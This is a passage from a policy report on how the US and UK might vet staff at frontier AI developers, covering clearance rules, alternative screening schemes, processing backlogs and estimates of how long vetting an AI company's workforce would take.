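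The intelligence agencies use another exception, which lets them require a polygraph if the first agency didn't give one. If the engineer got a Defense Department clearance on condition that she kept to her repayment plan, the CIA could reexamine her case. A company with several government customers therefore can't assume that staff cleared to work for one can work for another.

### Why clearances leave out most AI work

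American officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The executive order on classification also requires them to identify the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials normally can't classify a training method that a company developed with its own money, even if disclosing it could cause such damage, because it doesn't meet the first requirement.

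The reporting rules for clearance holders don't apply to AI company staff who have no clearance, as a case at OpenAI shows. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. A clearance holder would have had to report a continuing relationship like this if it involved personal ties or obligation. But Alfozan was a Saudi citizen, so he couldn't have held an ordinary clearance, and he didn't need one to work on OpenAI's commercial systems. According to the same article, OpenAI staff had worried since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that outsiders could easily obtain details of the company's technology.

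A company that wants government vetting for these jobs would need the government to classify part of its work, Congress to create another form of vetted access, or an agency to check its staff informally.

### Classifying part of the work

Some AI work is already classified because it involves existing government secrets. A model that an agency trains further on secret documents may reveal what they contain, so officials treat that copy as classified. Tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon can also involve secrets. In 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing an Anthropic model for this risk in a classified setting. Company staff who do such work can get clearances in the usual way.

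This protects the government's secrets much better than the company's. The original weights stay on commercial servers, where engineers without clearances maintain them, and a thief could steal the weights from there.

Congress could go further, as it did for nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel from the moment it exists, even if a private company creates it. Companies can operate under this system even if they are privately or foreign owned. A uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico has British, Dutch and German owners, who sell fuel to power companies, and the workers who handle its classified centrifuge technology need clearances.

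The comparison with AI fails because the enrichment plant's customers receive uranium without access to the centrifuges, whereas an AI company's customers use the model itself and can learn from its answers. Classifying the research would also exclude every researcher without citizenship, and people at rival firms and abroad already know many of the methods. It is also unsettled whether the government can keep privately developed ideas secret. In 1979 it sued the magazine The Progressive to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb that the writer had pieced together without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on the question.

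Classification seems sensible for weapons tests and for models that contain government secrets. Extending it to ordinary training methods would cause the company to lose much of its research team, and would protect information that may already have spread.

### A law for vetted access without secrets

The government requires checks for some private jobs that involve danger, even if they don't involve classified information. Nevo proposes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, work with DCSA on screening AI staff who have sensitive access. He says this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent.

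| Workers | Who searches official records | Who decides | Can non-citizens qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with unescorted access to nuclear power plants | FBI, which returns criminal records to the operator | The operator, under federal rules | Yes |
| Scientists working with the most dangerous pathogens | FBI | The health or agriculture department | Yes, with exceptions for some countries |
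| Workers in secure areas of ports | Transportation Security Administration | The same agency | Many lawful immigrants can |

The nuclear rules come closest to what an AI company needs. A nuclear operator verifies a worker's identity, past jobs and credit history, obtains criminal records and a psychological assessment, and trains supervisors to notice worrying behaviour. If it refuses a worker, it gives the reasons and provides an independent review inside the company. The rules for pathogens are a better guide to staffing, since many biologists, like many AI researchers, come from abroad.

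None of these three schemes was designed mainly to find foreign spies, so an applicant sent by a foreign intelligence service could pass all of them if they had no criminal record and no link to terrorism. An AI law would also have to let agencies search their counterintelligence files, and specify what they could do about a match they couldn't explain to the company. It would need to list the jobs it covers, or companies might submit everyone to be safe.

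Such schemes also depend on Congress renewing them. Chemical plants once had to check staff against the government's terrorist watch list, but the law requiring this lapsed in July 2023 and the plants lost access to the check. A similar lapse would leave an AI company very vulnerable if it had stopped doing its own screening.

### A check that returns only a recommendation

Just Security suggests a check that would give the company only a recommendation. This would be familiar to cleared contractors, who learn whether an employee is eligible without seeing the investigator's file.

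But the contractor's employee gets a statement of reasons and a hearing, while someone an agency quietly advises against may never learn why a promotion fell through. Few executives would ignore the advice and risk being blamed if the person later stole something. An agency could make its advice more useful by naming any conditions under which it would accept the person.

Agencies may also lack the legal authority to check a company's staff. The FBI generally needs a law that permits it to use criminal records to screen people for private jobs, and an employee's consent to a check doesn't by itself give an agency the power to carry one out. Until Congress acts, agencies can still train a company's interviewers, review its disclosure form and warn it about front companies that recruiters are using, none of which requires searching personal files.

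### Britain's wider test for vetting

British vetting also requires sponsorship by a government department or an approved contractor. The main differences are in who qualifies and why.

Security Check, the British level closest to an American Secret clearance, can also cover people who never see secret material but could cause as much damage as someone who does. A lower level, the Counter-Terrorist Check, applies to some airport staff who handle no government secrets. Britain could therefore vet people who guard model weights on existing principles, though a department would still have to agree to sponsor them.

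For a Security Check, officials look at the applicant's questionnaire, criminal and credit records, and any record held by MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Developed Vetting adds a long interview, a close look at the applicant's finances and inquiries with people who know them. Because the British system weighs residence heavily, an Indian citizen who has worked at Google DeepMind in London for six years could normally apply for a Security Check if a department sponsored the job. An Indian citizen on a temporary visa in San Francisco couldn't get an ordinary American clearance.

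Officials still have to ask about foreign ties, because long residence doesn't show whether someone's relatives are under pressure abroad. The residence test also delays recent arrivals, who may be the people a growing AI company most wants to hire. Departments can accept a shorter history when they have other ways of checking it.

In the British system, existing staff and contractors who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent panel, but job applicants can't. If an AI company had its recruits vetted before they started, they would therefore have no independent appeal.

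### What Washington has done since 2025

Nevo argued that the United States should develop the means to reach the highest security level before deciding whether to use them all. Under his plan, the White House would coordinate a sprint of two to three years covering hardware, software, buildings and people. Staff would be better screened and protected, and would have a clear way to report threats to the government. Those who could undermine a system on their own might need special protection. He also proposed data centres that the government would own and companies would help to run, like the Energy Department's laboratories. Work at such a site might finally give the government a reason to vet AI engineers, though a model isn't classified just because it is in a government building.

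Congress has approached the vetting of AI staff through procurement. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it told the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, including measures against insider threats. The bill by Senators Banks and Gillibrand would make large suppliers report their vetting policies. Neither creates a way for AI staff to get a clearance for commercial work.

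The strongest official step is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gives the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres, so an agency could fulfil the order without vetting anyone. The memorandum also depends on existing law and available money, and gives companies no right to demand help.

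Another part of the memorandum could lead to clearances for a few AI researchers. Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help with national security problems. Members who did classified work would need clearances, but these would be for the government's projects rather than their employers'.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency appears to have announced a partnership that includes vetting, though such work could be under way in secret. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the day after the deadline, Trump named Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology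 officer.

Clayton and Kupor are well placed to change vetting policy, because Clayton's office oversees the rules for clearances and Kupor's oversees those for suitability, the government's test of whether someone is fit for a federal job. It's less clear that they intend to apply this power to AI companies. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Its charter reportedly covers how the government learns of breaches and other incidents and how it responds under its existing powers. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

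### Government leverage over a private company

Officials gain leverage over a company when its staff depend on government vetting. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes how a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Trump later ordered agencies in NSPM-11 to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

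Anthropic could keep developing models during the dispute because most of its staff didn't need clearances. If everyone with custody of the model weights had needed one, officials could have slowed the company's research without accusing any individual of wrongdoing, by delaying clearance cases or withdrawing the company's facility clearance.

The simplest protection is to limit the government to advice and leave the decision to the company. A company can also maintain its own vetting, so that it can keep working, though less securely, if it loses official help. If Congress makes the checks compulsory, it could assign them to an office with no role in buying AI and set time limits for decisions. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants lawmakers to write the memorandum's main elements into law so that they bind later officials. His co-author Horowitz,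 who previously worked at the Pentagon, is more doubtful, warning that accountability rules work only if the people enforcing them respect checks and balances.

### Refusals for political reasons

Officials have used clearances against critics before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The energy secretary cancelled that decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been unfair.

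A case from April 2025 is closer to an AI company's position. Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered clearances suspended at organisations connected with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. The company said fewer than ten of its staff held clearances and that it expected little effect on its business. Krebs resigned within days. A frontier developer with hundreds of staff in vetted jobs would face far more pressure to let go of an outspoken employee.

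Defenders of government vetting can point to the published criteria, written reasons and hearings that contractors' employees receive. Courts have also acted when an order punishes a whole group. In 2025 federal judges struck down orders against several law firms, which had suspended their lawyers' clearances among other penalties, and the government appealed. But these safeguards work slowly, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a decision about one person. The safeguards are weakest for an informal recommendation, because there is no formal decision to challenge. A law on vetted access should therefore forbid officials from considering lawful political views or criticism of the government, and should let an outside judge see the secret evidence.

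### Staff who won't apply

Some employees would refuse to give the government a list of their relatives, debts and past drug use, especially after the theft of millions of such records in 2015. Others object to military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

People with access to intelligence compartments must also submit some of their writing for official review before publication, even after they leave the job, which could deter a researcher who hopes to return to a university.

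It is hard to estimate how many staff would refuse government vetting. The Google protest was about what the company's technology would do, so a check meant to keep foreign spies away from commercial weights might meet less resistance. A company could lose fewer people by requiring vetting only for the few jobs with direct custody of the weights and offering anyone who declines an equally good job elsewhere in the company. This becomes difficult if the training methods need the same protection, because the people who understand them best can't easily move to work that doesn't use them.

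## How long clearances take and where cases wait

An AI company that wins classified work waits first for its own facility clearance and then for each employee's clearance, which takes much longer. DCSA aims to complete 90 per cent of its facility and foreign-ownership reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and the rest within 30. Putting any ownership remedy in place should take 45 days on average.

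The latest published figures for contractors' employees cover April to June 2026. A first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average and a first Secret clearance took 197, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. Tom Giancoli of DCSA presented the figures at a meeting of officials and contractors.

| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
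| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| End-to-end time | 243 | 197 |

Cases now spend more than half their time in adjudication, after the investigator has finished. A manager who hears that an employee's investigation is complete may still wait four months for a decision.

An average is also a poor guide to how long any one person will wait. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator writing on ClearanceJobs, points out that one applicant may finish in 90 days while another with a complicated history waits 300. He wants DCSA to publish the full spread of waiting times every month. It now shows contractors a quarterly average, which is usually four to six months old by the time the public sees it.

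Many people start work before the final decision. Across the government, about 80 per cent of those being vetted can do so, although only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. DCSA doesn't publish the share of contractors' employees who get an interim clearance. Companies can fill a post faster by hiring someone who already has a clearance, because the Defense Department takes only a day or two to accept one when its holder moves within the department.

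### One quarter measured by several clocks

Government-wide figures for the same three months look far better than the contractors'. The Performance Accountability Council publishes most of them. It groups Top Secret cases with cases for other high-risk jobs, and Secret cases with cases for moderate-risk jobs, so its categories only roughly match clearance levels.

| What the clock measures, April to June 2026 | Top Secret level (days) | Secret level (days) |
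|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, end to end, all cases | 243 | 197 |
| Whole government, end to end, fastest 90 per cent (projected) | 146 | 82 |
| Contractors' employees, investigation only, all cases | 97 | 59 |
| All DCSA customers, investigation only, all cases | 82 | 57 |
| All DCSA customers, investigation only, fastest 90 per cent | 67 | 49 |
| Reporting agencies, preliminary decision that lets someone start work | 24 | 11 |

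Top Secret cases take either 67 or 243 days, depending on what is measured. The 67-day figure covers one stage and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. Congress established this "fastest 90 per cent" measure in 2004, and the council began reporting on all cases only this quarter. Including the slowest tenth raises the average for Top Secret investigations by 15 days.

The averages also cover different groups of people. Henderson notes that the government-wide figures include a very large number of military recruits. Many recruits are barely out of school and have few past addresses, jobs or debts to check.

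The comparison is fairer for the last quarter of 2025, when both sets of figures covered the fastest 90 per cent of cases from end to end. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors' employees waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives government-wide averages of 205 and 92. The gap was 22 days for Top Secret but 64 for Secret, which fits Henderson's explanation, since many recruits need only a Secret clearance. An AI company should base its plans on the contractors' figures.

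### The backlog since 2018

The number of pending investigations peaked at about 725,000 in the spring of 2018. In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management stopped using USIS, the contractor that did much of its fieldwork, after a cyberattack on the company. The government then had too few investigators for the work coming in.

Clearing this backlog was the first task of the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). Officials allowed more interviews by telephone and video, sent investigators to places with many applicants, and moved people due for a repeat investigation into automated checks.

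| Date | Pending investigations |
|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | About 725,000 |
| 2020 | About 200,000 |
| September 2024 | 259,000 |
| September 2025 | 162,000 |
| March 2026 | 101,000 |
| June 2026 | 121,000 |

The early figures include repeat investigations and some other types of case, which the council has left out since early 2022. First-time cases have therefore fallen less since 2018 than the table suggests.

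The number of pending cases fell to a low of about 98,000 in January 2026. DCSA had hoped to reach 80,000 by the end of September, but the number was rising again by the spring. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for April to June gives a figure of more than 152,000, compared with 121,000 in the council's main report for the same quarter. The council doesn't explain the difference. In both documents, it attributes the increase to new requests and to follow-up on continuous vetting alerts. Pending alert investigations tripled during the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

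### Why contractors still wait

Contractors' waits appear to have grown while the number of pending cases was far below its 2024 level. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the published average wait rose by 16 days for Top Secret clearances and 41 days for Secret clearances.

Some of this increase comes from the change in method, because the later figures include the slowest tenth of cases. In Top Secret investigations alone, including those cases adds about as many days as the whole Top Secret increase, so Top Secret waits may not have lengthened. The Secret increase is harder to explain this way. To settle the question, DCSA would have to publish both measures for the same contractors' cases.

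Clearing a backlog can also temporarily raise the average processing time. A case enters the statistics when it ends, so an agency that closes a file after 400 days adds a 400-day wait to that quarter's figures, even though its queue has shrunk. The Performance Accountability Council gave this as one reason end-to-end times were still high in late 2025.

A third explanation is that the published inventory counts only investigations. Suppose investigators and adjudicators each finish 1,000 cases a week, and the investigators speed up to 1,300. If the adjudicators' pace stays the same, the number of cases waiting for adjudication grows by 300 a week while the published inventory falls.

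The stage figures are consistent with the queue moving from investigation to adjudication. From July to September 2025, Top Secret cases across the government spent an average of 168 days in investigation and 40 in adjudication. By the following spring, contractors' cases spent 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication. These are different groups of people, so the figures don't measure the size of the shift. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors' adjudication times were already rising in late 2025, but it gave no cause.

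DCSA makes 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Adjudicators also have to judge serious alerts about people who already hold clearances. Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Contested cases take longer still, because they involve written replies and hearings.

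Software already approves many of the simplest cases. In 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable decisions across 34 agencies and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 per case. Applicants with debts or relatives abroad benefit less, because their files still need a human adjudicator. Adjudication of contractors' cases takes roughly eight times the government's goal of 15 days for Top Secret and twelve times its goal of 10 days for Secret.

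### What makes a case slow

Staffing limits how quickly DCSA can respond when demand jumps, because it can't train a new investigator in a few weeks. Requests began rising in February 2026, partly because the military and other agencies were hiring. Henderson mentions hiring freezes as another constraint. Following up on alerts about people who already have clearances adds to the workload and can delay new applicants.

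DCSA hopes that AI will relieve some of this pressure. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that, according to a DCSA official, the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. The headline's "months to hours" can't describe the whole process, since the average contractor's case that quarter still took more than six months.

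Missing or hard-to-get records delay individual cases. A small court may keep its files on paper, a former employer may have closed, and a foreign university may not answer. The investigator then has to find another source, such as a former colleague who can confirm the applicant's employment. DCSA's published averages don't show how many days this adds. The problem is likely to be worse at AI companies, where many employees have studied or worked abroad.

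Foreign ties take time to check even when every record is available, because the investigator may need answers from other agencies. Henderson says foreign involvement, money problems, criminal conduct and substance abuse can make a case take dramatically longer than average. The engineer in the invented case has two of these, debts and a brother at a state-owned company, so her employer should expect her to wait longer than 243 days for a Top Secret clearance.

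Mistakes on the form are easier to prevent. In spring 2026, investigating agencies rejected 2.9 per cent of submissions for faults such as missing fingerprints. Each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to fix, which adds less than half a day to the average across all cases. A company's security officer can avoid most of these delays by checking that the form is complete before sending it.

Alerts can also delay people who have already been cleared. At the meeting where Giancoli spoke, contractors complained that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and that DCSA sets no deadline for resolving it. They asked DCSA to involve the company's security officer sooner, since the officer usually knows how to reach the employee. DCSA said it would consider this and would work on better figures for how long alerts take to resolve.

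### The unfinished computer system

The government has been building a single computer system for background investigations since 2016, the year after the theft of the Office of Personnel Management's files. The system, called the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), is meant to serve most federal agencies and more than 13,000 companies and other organisations. The Defense Department expected to finish it in 2019. The department later promised the main functions by the end of fiscal 2023, missed that date too, and paused the project in early 2024.

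DCSA then dropped the plan to build everything from scratch. It is now rewriting the old systems' code and moving their data to cloud servers, and aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. The department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, about $1.1 billion of it on NBIS and the rest on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

Czyz judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The programme's managers haven't worked out its critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finishing date, or calculated how likely it is to finish on time. They replied that they develop the software in short cycles, and that a fixed critical path would misrepresent and constrain the work. Many programmers share that view, but the project's record gives Congress good reason to ask for more. Between April 2025 and January 2026, officials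 postponed at least 46 per cent of the milestones that depend on NBIS.

DCSA also had leadership problems. Justin Overbaugh, then its acting director, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that weak Defense Department oversight had "allowed DCSA to fail", according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that several members of Congress pressed for a permanent director, and the department named Joseph Tonon to the post in May.

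NBIS should shorten waits by letting agencies see one another's records, reuse fingerprints and approve more simple cases automatically. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said delays to the system had disrupted their introduction of continuous vetting. But the unfinished system can't be the main reason for slow investigations, because DCSA cut its Top Secret investigations from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 the following spring while NBIS was still incomplete. Those figures cover the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Finishing NBIS may speed up adjudication more than investigations, because people still have to read many files that software could approve.

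### Missed targets and unreliable figures

GAO has listed the clearance process as a high-risk government programme since 2018. In the first quarter of 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of first Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114 days. Agencies missed the goal in all 14 quarters covered by Czyz's figures, which begin in late 2021. They came closest in the second half of 2022, when the average was 127 days.

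The government-wide average was down to 148 days in the first quarter of 2026. That is still longer than the old goal, and the reform sets stricter goals of 75 days for Top Secret clearances and 40 for Secret.

The figures are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) recalculated 305 statistics that seven agencies were supposed to report for the spring of 2024, and found 39 per cent inaccurate and another 24 per cent incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on waiting times, 36 were wrong, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. GAO didn't choose the agencies at random, but together they report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances.

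Most of the errors in waiting times came from one mistake at DCSA. To find the average for the fastest 90 per cent, an agency should drop the slowest 10 per cent of cases overall, then calculate the average for every stage from the remaining cases. DCSA instead dropped the slowest investigations from its investigation average and the slowest adjudications from its adjudication average, even when those cases were among the fastest 90 per cent overall. This made every stage look faster than it was. At the General Services Administration, the reported time for initiation was 28 days when it should have been 36.

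DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, and it affected 95 per cent of the government's completed clearances. The Performance Accountability Council included the results in its public reports. In one case the error made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed. DCSA has since corrected the method, so stage times from before and after October 2024 cannot be reliably compared.

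The official clock also started only when the applicant submitted the form, so it left out the 3 to 10 days people typically take to fill it in and the 2 to 5 days for any corrections. ODNI, which collects the data, planned to include this time from fiscal 2026.

GAO recommended that ODNI set up a proper process for checking agencies' data and tell agencies how to check their own. ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed outright, but the council then said it would act on the recommendations. GAO later said ODNI had still not dealt with the problem. A company can use the published averages to plan in months, but small changes from one quarter to the next are unreliable.

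### Little's law

A simple rule from the mathematics of queues connects the size of a backlog with the length of the wait. John Little, an American operations researcher, published a proof of it in 1961:

cases pending = arrivals per day × average days waiting

If the queue is stable, the number of pending cases roughly equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average wait in months. Any one of these figures can be calculated from the other two, provided all three cover the same cases and the same stage.

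The Performance Accountability Council counted about 399,000 first-time DCSA investigations at the Secret level and 142,000 at the Top Secret level in the year to March 2026. That makes 541,000 a year, or about 1,482 a day. At the end of March, 100,696 cases were pending. Dividing the pending cases by the daily rate gives an average wait of about 68 days.

DCSA reported that all cases that quarter took an average of 61 days at the Secret level and 108 at the Top Secret level. The average weighted by number of cases is about 73 days. The two results are close, considering that the law applies to a stable queue and the number of pending cases had halved over the year.

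If arrivals continued at the same rate, the 121,000 cases pending in June would imply a wait of about 82 days. The reported average for April to June was about 64 days, but it covers cases already finished, so the waits of people who joined the longer queue will count toward later averages. Unless DCSA completes more cases per day, investigation times are likely to rise.

The same calculation shows that DCSA's goals for investigation times and pending cases don't match. It wants to complete Secret investigations in 15 days and Top Secret ones in 45, an average of about 23 days for its mix of cases. With 1,482 cases arriving a day, that would leave about 34,000 pending, less than half of the 80,000 it had hoped to reach by September 2026. The calculation would work equally well for adjudication, now the longest stage for contractors, but the council's inventory doesn't include the cases waiting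 there.

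## How many years it would take to vet a frontier developer's workforce

A Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days for one employee. Clearing a whole company takes longer, because the company can't send in every form on the same day and keeps hiring in the meantime. No agency or company has published an estimate for a frontier developer, but published headcounts, official waiting times and a few guesses are enough for a rough one.

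### How large the companies are

Anthropic has disclosed the most because it had to describe itself to investors before selling shares. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company reported about 5,300 employees as of 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

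That is a net gain of about 4,360 people in 21 months, or nearly 2,500 a year. The company must have hired more people than that, since some recruits replaced people who left. The workforce doubled about every eight and a half months, which is only slightly longer than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. At that pace, the company would almost double in size while an employee waited for a clearance.

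The workforce may not keep growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount had grown a little more than fivefold. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company attributes this partly to its own model, which wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. If AI agents do work that once needed larger teams, there will be fewer people to vet. But each employee will also direct more software with access to the company's systems, so one bad hire could do more damage.

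The only source for OpenAI is a press report. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the company planned to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The plan implies adding nearly 400 people a month. Many of them would work in sales and product development, so they may not need to see the company's research.

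Alphabet tells investors that the whole group employs more than 180,000 people, but it gives no separate headcount for Google DeepMind. Many of DeepMind's staff work in London, where the British residence test would apply to them instead of the American citizenship test.

### The formula and a worked example

A simple formula gives the time from the decision to start until the last member of the existing staff has an answer:

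total time = set-up + (eligible staff ÷ cases submitted per month) + wait per case

Set-up covers everything that must happen before the company submits its first form. The middle term is the time the company needs to submit everyone's forms. The wait appears only once because the cases overlap. The company sends in February's forms while the government works on January's.

The example uses an invented company about the size of Anthropic.

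| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | Rounded from Anthropic's headcount |
| Share who are US citizens | 60 per cent | A guess, since no developer publishes the figure |
| Cases submitted | 250 a month | A guess about what a new security office could manage |
| Set-up | 6 months | A guess, and optimistic for a company without a government customer |
| Wait per case | 243 days, or 8 months | Average for contractors' first Top Secret clearances, April to June 2026 |
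| Refusals, departures and staff who won't apply | None | A simplification |

Sixty per cent of the company's 5,000 employees, or 3,000 people, are citizens and eligible for an ordinary clearance. The other 2,000 are not citizens and can't hold one. At 250 cases a month, the company needs 12 months to submit the 3,000 cases. With six months of set-up before the first submission and an eight-month wait for a decision after the last, the whole process takes 26 months. The first decisions arrive in about month 14, and half the eligible staff have one by month 20.

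The average case in the last batch finishes at twenty-six months. An engineer in that batch with debts and relatives abroad could easily wait until the third year.

The example also assumes that an agency would sponsor 3,000 people at one company. Current rules don't allow this, because most of these employees would never do classified work. The estimate therefore describes how quickly the existing clearance system could vet the workforce if the law allowed it.

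### Hiring while the queue moves

If the company recruits 2,500 people a year and every recruit waits 243 days for a clearance, Little's law gives about 1,660 people waiting at any moment. If as many people leave as join, so that the company stays at 5,000, about a third of its staff will always be waiting.

This overstates the queue if recruits resemble existing staff. In that case, 60 per cent of recruits would be citizens, about 1,000 people would be waiting at any time, and another 1,000 who can't apply would join the company each year.

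Recruits also compete with existing staff for the 250 monthly places. If 125 eligible people join each month, half the company's submissions go to newcomers. By the end of set-up, 750 of them have joined the original 3,000 in the queue, and from then on the queue shrinks by only 125 a month. The formula becomes:

total time = set-up + (eligible staff + eligible recruits during set-up) ÷ (cases per month − eligible recruits per month) + wait per case

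In the example this is 6 + (3,750 ÷ 125) + 8, or 44 months. The existing staff can still finish in 26 months if the company submits their forms first, but the recruits then have to wait. After 36 months, a new engineer can apply in her first week, and she then waits eight months like everyone else.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table gives the total in months when one assumption is halved or doubled and the others stay the same. Before any change, the total is 26 months without hiring and 44 months with it.

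| Assumption changed | Halved, no hiring | Doubled, no hiring | Halved, with hiring | Doubled, with hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing eligible staff | 20 | 38 | 32 | 68 |
| Cases submitted per month | 38 | 20 | Never | 24 |
| Set-up time | 23 | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Wait per case | 22 | 34 | 40 | 52 |
| Eligible recruits per month | – | – | 32 | Never |

"Never" means that eligible people join at least as fast as the company can submit their forms, so the queue doesn't shrink.

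The total time depends most on how many cases the company submits each month and how many people need vetting. The government's waiting time makes less difference for a growing company, though it receives most of the public attention. Halving DCSA's waiting time would save the company four months, while doubling the company's monthly submissions would save 20 months in the version with hiring.

Even a company that submitted all its forms on one day would need 14 months, six for set-up and eight for the wait.

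Vetting would take less time if a smaller share of staff were citizens. If only 30 per cent were, the company would finish in 20 months instead of 26, but 3,500 people would have no clearance. The number of months therefore means little without the number of people left out.

### Three groups of staff and three routes

A company could limit the deepest check to the people with access to the model weights (assumed here to be 300) or extend it to all research staff (assumed to be 2,000).

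A frontier developer can vet its workforce in three ways. It can do the vetting privately, ask the government to search official records and return a recommendation (if an agency has the authority to do so), or seek full security clearances.

The table keeps the rate of 250 cases a month for all three and ignores hiring. For private vetting it assumes three months of set-up and one month per case. For full clearances it uses the same figures as before.

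The figures for government-assisted checks are the least certain because these checks have no track record for AI staff. The nearest official equivalent is a preliminary determination, which lets someone start work based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most productive record searches. The Performance Accountability Council wants agencies, by the end of fiscal 2028, to make most of these decisions for high-risk jobs within 45 days. The table uses 45 days and adds 12 months, which is a guess, for agreeing on the arrangement and setting it up. If Congress took two years to pass a law first, every entry in that column would be at least a year too low.

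| Who the company vets | Private vetting | Government-assisted check | Full clearance | Staff a full clearance leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people with access to the weights | 5 months | 15 months | 15 months | 120 |
| 2,000 research staff | 12 months | 22 months | 19 months | 800 |
| All 5,000 staff | 24 months | 34 months | 26 months | 2,000 |

Full clearances would take less time than assisted checks for the two larger groups because they cover 40 per cent fewer people. The difference in coverage may be larger among research staff, who probably include a higher share of non-citizens than sales or human resources staff.

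Private vetting is quickest for small groups. Its rate depends on how many investigators the company hires. If a case with interviews takes 15 hours of work and an investigator has 130 hours a month for casework, each investigator finishes between eight and nine cases a month. The company would then need about 29 investigators to finish 250 cases a month. With only ten, vetting the 300 people with access to the weights would take about seven and a half months in all.

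Vetting continues after the first round. Thiergart and colleagues want even the lowest of their five grades rescreened every 18 months. For 5,000 people, that means at least 278 checks a month, more than the 250 first-time checks a month allowed for in the table. About 200 new recruits would also need checks each month. The repeat checks of junior staff would mostly be quick searches of records, but a company that vets everyone needs a permanent vetting department and should budget for one from the start.

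Vetting only the people who can reach the weights also leaves the training methods exposed. A company that wants to protect both has to plan for at least the second row of the table.

### One company's cases in the national queue

An AI company's cases would hardly change the national queue. Five thousand new cases would add about 3 per cent to DCSA's pending investigations in the spring of 2026, by the higher of the Performance Accountability Council's two counts. Since January, the queue had grown by more than ten times the invented company's workforce.

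The company's 250 cases would add about 2 per cent to the nearly 12,000 first-time Top Secret cases that DCSA receives each month, and three such companies would add about 6 per cent. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA already has roughly 984,000 contractor employees in continuous vetting, and the company's cleared staff would join them.

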